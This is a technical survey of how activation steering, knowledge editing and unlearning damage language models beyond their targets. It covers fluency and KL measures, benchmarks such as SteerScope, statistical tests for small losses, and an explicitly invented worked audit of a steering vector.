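Here g₂(k) is the share of the text's two-word sequences that are k, and g₃(k) is the same for three-word sequences. A 64-word text made up of one repeated word scores 0, and one that alternates between two words scores about 2. If no two-word sequence occurs twice, the score is 11.9, the maximum for that length. A list of 64 different words in random order also gets this maximum, so the measure doesn't detect gibberish that doesn't repeat itself. It also doesn't detect fluent answers to the wrong question.

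Having a language model grade the fluency of each answer can catch more kinds of damage. One widely used judge gives 0 for incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 for text with noticeable errors and 2 for nearly perfect text. It is told to ignore relevance, so drift from the question needs a separate score. In an earlier check with five people, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as one person's ratings correlated with another's (0.57). Neither correlation is high, so single grades are unreliable and averages over many answers are more useful. For unlearning, *Less is More* (2026) combines a fluency score on the forgotten material with a description of the output, which separates refusals from blank or nonsensical answers.

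Generated text can lose coherence with little change in standard benchmark scores. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as evil, humorous and sycophantic, and had a judge model rate the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell only at strengths greater than those at which coherence collapsed. Perplexity did not reliably track coherence either. In Qwen, it rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence fell faster when steering strengthened the persona.

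The coherence score in that study also measures more than fluency, because the judge lowers it for hallucinations and confusion. Steering towards hallucination would therefore reduce the score even if every sentence were grammatical. This is much less of a problem for other personas, such as a humorous one.

### Steering strength and language-modelling loss

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive how the loss depends on steering strength α in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. The vector is the difference between the model's average representation of contexts that express a concept and of contexts that don't. For each token z, let M(z) be the average of ln p(z | c) over the first group of contexts minus its average over the second. M(z) is high for tokens that are typical of the concept. For small α, the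 average loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ ½ · α² · Σ π_c · Var_c(M)

where π_c is the share of context c in the training data, and the variance runs over the next tokens after c. If two tokens are equally likely and have M equal to 1 and −1, the variance is 1. A strength of 0.1 then adds 0.005 nats and a strength of 0.2 adds 0.02. Because this model is perfectly trained, the rise in loss is also the average KL divergence from the unsteered model, and the formula matches the earlier approximation for small changes.

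At very high steering strength, the loss levels off. A transformer normalises its activations before it computes the output, so once the steering vector is much larger than everything else, the output depends only on the vector, and every context leads to the same next-token distribution. Always picking the most likely token then repeats one token forever, while sampling produces unconnected tokens.

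Between these extremes, most tokens first become more likely and then less likely, as a few come to dominate. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at a lower strength than related ones, so in a middle range the concept is prominent and the text is still varied.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models with vectors for twelve concepts. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose from its minimum near zero strength and levelled off at high strength, as predicted. The concept usually appeared more often as strength increased. But in some settings a dash or a full stop became the most likely token, and the output degenerated.

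One suggestion is to first rule out intervention strengths at which a few tokens dominate the output or the output stops depending on the prompt. The developer can then choose the strength that best expresses the concept while keeping the rise in loss below a set limit. If the loss is measured on existing text, this limit would still miss errors that grow as the model writes.

The range of usable strengths can be narrow. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested DiffMean, which uses a vector of this kind, on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. As the strength rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the score for expressing the concept rose from 0.50 to 0.82, but a combined score for fluency and following instructions fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the concept score was even higher, but the combined score was 0.04. The judge was giving incoherent text high concept scores because it contained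 words related to the concept, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have picked a strength that ruined the output.

### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced the SteerScope test suite in October 2026. SteerScope measures this trade-off for 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are two forms of prompting, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights.

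The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the intended concept. Eleven measure side effects, namely fluency, relevance to the question, following precise instructions, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless requests. The other three measure how well steering transfers to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it is given. For most methods, the fluency test covers 500 concepts with ten instructions each, and the judge rates every answer from 0 to 2.

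No activation-steering method beat prompting without causing more side effects. The prompting method was Prompt Steering, in which another language model writes a short instruction for each concept. The strongest activation-steering method was A-PSR, which learns a steering direction for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, but worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

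This result depends little on how the side effects are weighted. For each model, in more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights favoured just a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model, so a developer who cares about only one or two side effects may find a steering method that does better than prompting.

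A separate test used 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the gain in concept score in English and the loss of fluency in English and in the other four languages. All values are on the 0–2 scale and relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Type | 2B: concept gain | 2B: fluency loss, English | 2B: fluency loss, other | 9B: concept gain | 9B: fluency loss, English | 9B: fluency loss, other |
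|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | Prompt | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | Learned | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| LoReFT | Learned | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| RePS | Learned | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HyperSteer | Learned | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| SSV | Learned | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
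| DiffMean | Not optimised | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| LAT | Not optimised | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Learned interventions generally had a better trade-off between concept gain and fluency than vectors computed directly from activations. One possible reason is that training takes the model's output into account, whereas computing an average difference between activations doesn't. However, on the 9B model, the learned vector SSV achieved less than half of DiffMean's concept gain and lost more fluency.

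Fluency also depends on where the model is steered. Steering the 2B model with S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, reduced English fluency by 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the version that acts on every layer. Narrowing the intervention can also help. Izawa and colleagues found that text stayed much more coherent when they steered only three attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, than when they steered the model's main stream of activations.

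In other languages, steering usually expressed the concept about as well as in English but did more damage to the answers. Among the 13 methods with a substantial overall benefit on the 2B model, relevance fell further than in English for 11 and fluency for 9. HyperSteer's loss of relevance, for example, rose from 0.34 to 0.72. On the 9B model, relevance fell further for 14 of 15 such methods and fluency for 10. Each method's steering strength was chosen on English prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

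The task itself causes some loss of relevance, because the model has to bring in a concept that may have nothing to do with the question. But the loss can be small, as in English, where prompting lowered the 2B model's relevance by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.48 for A-PSR.

Weak steering with some vectors raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, and reversing those vectors either removed the gain or made accuracy worse than without steering. This doesn't contradict the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which concerns average loss over all text rather than accuracy on one test.

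SteerScope probably understates damage to long answers because its fluency test stops at 128 tokens. If each token had a 0.5% chance of error, 53% of answers would still have no errors at that point. An answer that never ends would also look the same as one that the limit had cut short.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), an earlier comparison, found a wider gap between steering and prompting. Steered answers had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted answers, and a relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting.

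### Fluency after knowledge edits

Knowledge edits can leave fluency intact, at least by its usual measure, n-gram entropy. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes applying 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits at once to the models LLaDA and Dream with a version of MEMIT. The models then continued 100 prompts about the edited subjects for 64 tokens each. For LLaDA, entropy stayed close to its original value at every number of edits, and for Dream it showed no systematic decline.

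One reason may be that an edit acts mainly when the model reads a particular subject's name, whereas a steering vector acts on every token. The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, which write from left to right. Masked diffusion models fill in missing words in any order, so an early error may have less influence on the rest. The edits were also made in one batch, which avoids the build-up that can make a model collapse after thousands of sequential edits.

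### Fluency after unlearning with a retain penalty

Unlearning can destroy a model's ability to write fluently even when a retain penalty preserves much of its multiple-choice accuracy. Ling and colleagues used GradDiff to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with an ordinary loss on Wikipedia text as the penalty. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 50.8%. On MMLU questions with some forget-related text inserted, it chose the right option 47.3% of the time. But when it wrote out answers to 500 such questions, every answer was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive, while none of the original model's answers were.

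The damage probably extended to prompts without forget-related text. On TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's score for truthful written answers fell from 34.8 to 0.0.

RMU produced no degenerate answers on the same 500 questions, and its TruthfulQA score barely changed. But when a harmless question followed one about hazardous knowledge, the RMU model's answers scored only 28 out of 100 for overlap with the original model's. Harmless rewording also lowers this score, but the answer about accidents shows that some of the difference is real drift.

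A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure either. Lu and colleagues used SCRUB to make a Llama 2 model forget 400 of *TOFU*'s question-answer pairs. SCRUB pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeps it close to them on the retain set. On the retain set, the share of the correct answers' wording that the model reproduced still fell from 0.90 to 0.30. The three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the drop was smaller on Qwen3-8B, from 0.81 to 0.64. A fluent but wrong answer would also lower this score, so the score doesn't measure how much of the output was gibberish.

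Lu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the forget term, which raises the loss on the correct answer. Any output that makes that answer unlikely achieves this, so repeating "keen" works as well as giving a sensible alternative. Their method, DareU, instead uses reinforcement learning to make the model's answers harder for a classifier to trace to the unwanted data. It also applies its KL penalty to the model's own answers to the retain questions, which includes contexts that a penalty on existing text would miss.

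With DareU, the Llama model scored 0.80 on the retain set and 0.41 on the forgotten questions, where the retrained model scored 0.38. DareU changes both the forget term and the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Generating the answers also takes time. DareU took 471 seconds, compared with 257 for SCRUB and 1,224 for retraining.

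## How off-target damage is detected

A low retain-set penalty means only that a model changed little on the retain set, so an evaluator needs other tests to find damage elsewhere. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, because their results show where the more demanding ones are most needed.

### The order of tests

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
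| Internal signs, such as weight growth or shifted activations | Access to both models' internals and, for activations, about a hundred texts | Whether the change affects the answers |
| KL and perplexity on text outside the retain set | Both models and many kinds of text | Errors that grow as the model writes |
| Questions graded by distance from the target | A ranking of topics and questions on each | Skills with no place in the ranking, such as arithmetic |
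| Broad benchmarks never used for tuning | Thousands of new questions with known answers | Damage to a narrow subject |
| Free generation | Long answers and a reliable judge | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Comparison with a retrained model | The original training data and the compute to retrain | Useful skills that retraining would also remove |

*RippleBench* already supplies graded questions for biology. The benchmarks should include tasks that require a written solution, because Raj's steering settings passed three multiple-choice tests and still damaged written maths. Free-generation tests should run well past 128 tokens, where SteerScope's fluency test stops. A retrained version of a large language model is rarely available, so the original model usually has to serve as the reference.

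### Internal warning signs

An evaluator can measure weight growth and the rotation of singular directions without running the model on any text. Rotation accompanied the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found in long runs of *AlphaEdit*. But it can also be harmless, as with MOSE, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

Shifted activations are a more direct sign. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *SAGE*, measure them after unlearning, whatever method produced the change. For one weight matrix, let Δ be the total change in the weights and let X hold the matrix's inputs on retain text, with one row per token. The squared shift in its outputs is

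‖XΔ‖²

In knowledge editing, a covariance penalty limits this shift. In the unlearning run that *SAGE* uses as an illustration, the shift rose sharply and retained ability fell substantially even after forgetting had largely levelled off. A developer who monitored the shift could have stopped the run earlier.

*SAGE* also uses the measure to repair models. It shrinks the update along each main direction of the retain inputs by a factor of 1/(1 + λσ²), where σ² is the total squared input in that direction. With λ = 5, the update keeps 2% of its size along a direction with σ² = 10 and 95% along one with σ² = 0.01. *SAGE* then scales up the remaining update until the model forgets as much as it did before the repair. Across several unlearning methods and three Llama models on *TOFU*, the average score for how much of the retained answers a model can reproduce rose from 0.587 to 0.741. Much of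 the original shift was therefore unnecessary for forgetting.

The measure needs little data. *SAGE* uses 128 retain examples by default. For one unlearning method on the smallest Llama model, the retained score was 0.627 without the repair, 0.713 with 16 examples and 0.734 with 128.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect. In one test on the same model, before scaling the update back up, the repair removed an average of 98.7% of the squared shift on retain text and 95.9% on forget text, so the shifts from the damage and from the intended change shrank almost equally. If the evaluator uses only retain text, the measure also misses the same damage as the penalty, so an evaluator should compare the shift on several kinds of text, including code, maths and conversation.

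### KL on neighbouring prompts

Early tests of knowledge edits often compared the probabilities of only two answers. The CounterFact benchmark tests an edit to a fact about one subject using prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct. The edited model passes a prompt if it still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found side effects that this check misses. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued "Obama was born in", the edited model completed it with "Rome". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", and comparing only two answers would not detect this.

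Two proposed remedies are CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, and neighbourhood KL, which compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit. The table gives their results for GPT-J, with pass rates as percentages and KL values in millionths, as printed.

| Model | Pass rate, plain prompt | Pass rate, edit stated first | KL, plain prompt | KL, edit stated first |
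|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | – | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

MEMIT appeared to do almost no damage on plain prompts. When the prompt began with a statement of the edit, MEMIT's pass rate halved and fine-tuning became the safest method. Some of the drop comes from the prompt itself, because the added statement contains the wrong answer. Even the unedited model scored 20 points lower with it.

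The printed KL values are too small to be nats per prompt. When the prompt stated the edit first, ROME changed the average gap between the two answers' probabilities from 0.11 to −0.12. A change that large requires an average divergence of at least 0.026 nats. The code probably divided the values by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens. If so, ROME's true figure is about 0.9 nats, and the comparison between methods still holds.

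In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures respond to the strength of the retain penalty. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, and varied the penalty's weight, λ, by a factor of 10,000.

| λ | Average KL (nats) | Most likely token unchanged (%) | Two-answer pass rate (%) |
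|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 89.3 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 87.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 87.2 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

At the usual setting of 15,000, the most likely next token had changed on 23% of the prompts, but the pass rate had fallen by only 1.6 points. The pass rate ranked the settings in nearly the right order, but it varied by only 2.6 points across them, a difference that noise can easily hide. *AlphaEdit* also looked about as safe as MEMIT by pass rate (87.2% against 87.7%), although *AlphaEdit*'s KL was nearly 50% higher, at 0.63.

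Accuracy against a fixed answer can mislead in other ways. On ZsRE, the unedited Llama model's answers agreed with the benchmark's for only 33% of 2,000 questions meant to test preserved knowledge. On the rest, it predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly when given the preceding tokens. For instance, "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was.

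KL also has limits. Liu and colleagues measured it only at the end of the question, so it is weak evidence about a long answer. A harmless change of wording raises it as much as an error can. A low value may also mean that the intervention failed. WISE had a KL of 0.09, but only 18% of its edits succeeded. The comparison also assumes that a stronger penalty preserves more knowledge, which may not be true outside the data the penalty covers.

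Measuring perplexity on new text takes less compute, but as with the ordinary loss, better predictions on some texts can hide worse ones on others. For both measures, an evaluator should look at each kind of text separately and at the worst 1% of prompts as well as the average.

### Measuring side effects on 67 behaviours

KL measures how far the predictions moved, but not which behaviours changed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others, then tried to predict those effects without steering. The behaviours range from empathy and humour to refusing risky requests and writing secure code. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

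Each behaviour had a steering vector made from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. A vector counted as valid only if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors passed in each model. Behaviours whose vectors failed stayed in the study as possible side effects.

They then found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and steered at five evenly spaced strengths within it. They used 16 test prompts from each of six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. They generated four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.

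For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the score for behaviour j as the strength of vector i increased. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the matrix entry M_ij. Multiplying it by wᵢ, the width of the range of strengths for that vector, gives the total effect:

Δ_ij = wᵢ · M_ij

If steering towards initiative raises the score for giving examples from 2.0 to 2.9 across the range, the effect is +0.9.

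To separate real effects from noise, Ong and colleagues tested whether each average slope differed from zero, given how much the slopes varied between prompts. For Gemma-3-4B, this meant 3,432 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 172 would have looked significant even if steering had no side effects at all. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

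p ≤ 0.05 · k / m

where m is the number of tests. It accepts every result up to that rank, and no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false on average. For Gemma-3-4B it accepted 1,124 effects, so perhaps 56 are false alarms.

Several checks support the matrix. Two versions built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small check, random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The study could typically detect effects of 0.10 to 0.12 points. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.93). Agreement with a person was weaker, and when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviours, the judge reached the preset level of agreement on only four.

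Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. One pattern, ranging from terse answers to longer, more helpful ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Differences in length alone explained at most 19%.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Comparing two steering vectors by their cosine is a common but weak way to predict whether they will have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% with the best of several refinements. Cosine is symmetric, so it cannot capture the fact that side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.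 Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A low cosine with the refusal vector also did not guarantee that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

Their own forecast uses only the unsteered model. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers, they fit a linear map W that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steering layer. They also fit a linear probe r_j that estimates the score for behaviour j from the later activation. The forecast for vector vᵢ is

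⟨W·vᵢ, r_j⟩

W carries the steering vector forward through the model, and the probe measures how much the result resembles behaviour j. Because the vector and the probe are different, the forecast of how steering one behaviour affects another can change when the two behaviours are swapped.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for vectors held out of the fitting. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

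| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Predicting that a vector will have the same side effects as a similar vector works best, but it requires an already measured matrix. The forecast's main weakness appears to be the probes, since replacing W·vᵢ with the real activation shift, measured by steering the model, clearly improved the correlation only on Gemma-3-12B.

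The forecast predicted the right direction for 68% to 78% of the tenth of side effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its advantage over cosines is much smaller on this test than in the correlations. Cosines were right 66% to 75% of the time, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on any of the three models. However, the forecast can also cover behaviours for which no steering vector works.

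The forecast also misses most of the large effects. That top tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the largest effects, although the forecast had the direction right for at least 90% of those it identified. The average amount a behaviour moves when other behaviours are steered is a better guide to size. Of the five behaviours that this average ranked highest for each vector, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. An evaluator can use both to decide what to test first, but a behaviour that neither flags still needs a test.

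### How many questions a test needs

A small loss can disappear in the noise of a benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those that could have tested the same skill. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 64 questions and 70% accuracy, this is √(0.21/64), or about 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 81%.

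Giving the original and changed models the same questions removes much of this noise, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only questions whose outcome changes matter. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if the two models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is

√( f / N )

where f is the share of questions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 1,500 questions and f = 10%, it is √(0.1/1,500), or about 0.8 points. Two separate sets of 1,500 questions at 70% accuracy would give about 1.7.

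Even 0.8 points is large compared with a 1-point loss. Suppose that 83 questions change from right to wrong and 67 change from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.1 points. If the intervention did no harm, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 83 of the 150 would go from right to wrong about 11% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of damage. This calculation is a one-sided McNemar's test.

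With 1,500 questions and a 5% threshold, the test in the example has only about a 34% chance of detecting a true loss of 1 point. Raising this chance, called the test's power, to 80% takes about 6,200 questions. Ruling out a 1-point loss is just as hard. With 1,500 questions, the changed model would have to score about 0.3 points higher than the original for the evaluator to be 95% confident that the true loss was below 1 point.

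Large tests can reveal small losses in accuracy. Using 20,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after lowering the numerical precision of its attention calculations. But changed answers alone don't prove damage. Rounding differences changed the outcome on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions when a model was rerun or run on different hardware, without a significant loss of accuracy.

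Another suggestion is to leave out questions whose outcome rarely changes. After nearly half of one benchmark was removed, the remaining questions still showed 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two forms of compression. Leaving questions out is riskier when an intervention causes rare, severe failures, because those failures may occur on questions that the original model always gets right.

The formulas assume that the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. *RippleBench*'s five questions on each article should likewise count as a group.

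Testing on random prompts can miss rare failures. If 1% of prompts cause a severe failure, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. An evaluator who sees no failures in n random prompts can therefore be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

### Why the intervention must be fixed before the final test

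When a developer picks the best of many versions by test score, that score usually understates the damage. Suppose a developer tries 20 vectors, each with a true loss of 2 points, on a test with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best result will show a loss of only about 0.5 points on average. Retesting that vector on new questions would give an average estimate of 2 points. The same thing happened in Raj's experiment, where most settings chosen to keep the loss within 1 point exceeded that limit on new questions.

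The developer should choose the layer, strength and penalty weight using one set of questions, then fix those settings and test them once on a different set. The evaluator should write down the tests and the acceptable losses beforehand. Luo and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each vector before looking at any final results, and they kept a record of every failed run.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold, a harmless intervention has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real damage harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a broad search for side effects, where the evaluator can follow up each alarm with new questions.

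Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one decision. Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is spread widely, and testing the largest drop works best when the damage affects a single benchmark. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, is a compromise between the two.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also make a test impossible to pass. Luo and colleagues first compared their vector with 100 random vectors of each type, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. Correcting for three comparisons tripled it to about 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 random vectors of each type to reach that threshold, and used 320.

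The absence of a significant loss doesn't show that an intervention is safe, because a small test rarely detects one. A better rule is to set an acceptable loss for each skill and approve the intervention only if the confidence interval for every loss lies below its limit. If the true loss on any skill exceeds its limit, the chance of wrongly approving the intervention is at most 5%, however many skills are tested. But a harmless intervention may fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four.

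### A worked audit

Suppose a developer trains a steering vector to shorten a chat model's answers (the numbers here are invented). The retain set is 2,000 everyday chat prompts, and after training the average KL on them is 0.02 nats. The developer compares nine strengths on a development set, picks one and keeps it fixed. An evaluator then writes down that the model may lose up to 2 points on knowledge, programming and maths, and up to 5 points on following requests for a detailed answer, because those requests are close to the target behaviour.

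A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so the evaluator starts with activations. A few layers after the steering layer, the vector shifts them by 4% of their length on chat prompts and by 12% on maths problems. On new text, the average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models is 0.02 nats for encyclopedia articles, 0.03 for code and 0.11 for worked maths solutions. A forecast based on unsteered answers also predicts that steering will reduce the number of examples and explanations. These results don't prove damage, but they suggest that maths is the most likely place for it, so the evaluator collects more maths problems than planned before running any of them.

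In the main tests, the original and steered models answer the same new questions. "Lost" counts the questions that only the original model gets right, and "gained" counts those that only the steered model gets right. The 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side.

| Test | Questions | Lost | Gained | Net loss in points (90% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for detail | 800 | 40 | 16 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 5 | Pass |
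| Knowledge | 6,000 | 150 | 138 | 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7) | 2 | Pass |
| Programming | 500 | 22 | 18 | 0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) | 2 | Undecided |
| Maths | 3,000 | 210 | 90 | 4.0 (3.1 to 4.9) | 2 | Fail |

For maths, 300 of the 3,000 outcomes changed. The standard error is about 0.57 points, so the interval around the 4.0-point loss runs from 3.06 to 4.94 points, entirely above the 2-point limit. The measured loss in programming is small, but 500 tasks are too few to tell whether the true loss exceeds the limit. If the true loss is 0.8 points, the evaluator would need about 3,400 tasks for an 80% chance of a pass.

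The evaluator then has the steered model write 600 long answers and finds no broken text, which puts the rate of such failures below about 0.5%. In the maths answers lost to steering, the model often skips a step and then makes a mistake. To test whether brevity alone explains the lost points, the evaluator gives the unsteered model a written instruction that produces equally short answers. With that instruction, the unsteered model loses only 1.0 point on the same maths problems, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.6, so most of the damage comes from the vector. No data were removed, so there is no retrained model to compare with the steered one.

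The evaluator rejects the vector for general use. The developer could use the written instruction instead, once it passes the other tests, or add worked maths solutions to the retain set and retrain the vector. The retrained vector would need the whole audit again, with maths problems that nobody has used to choose or improve it.
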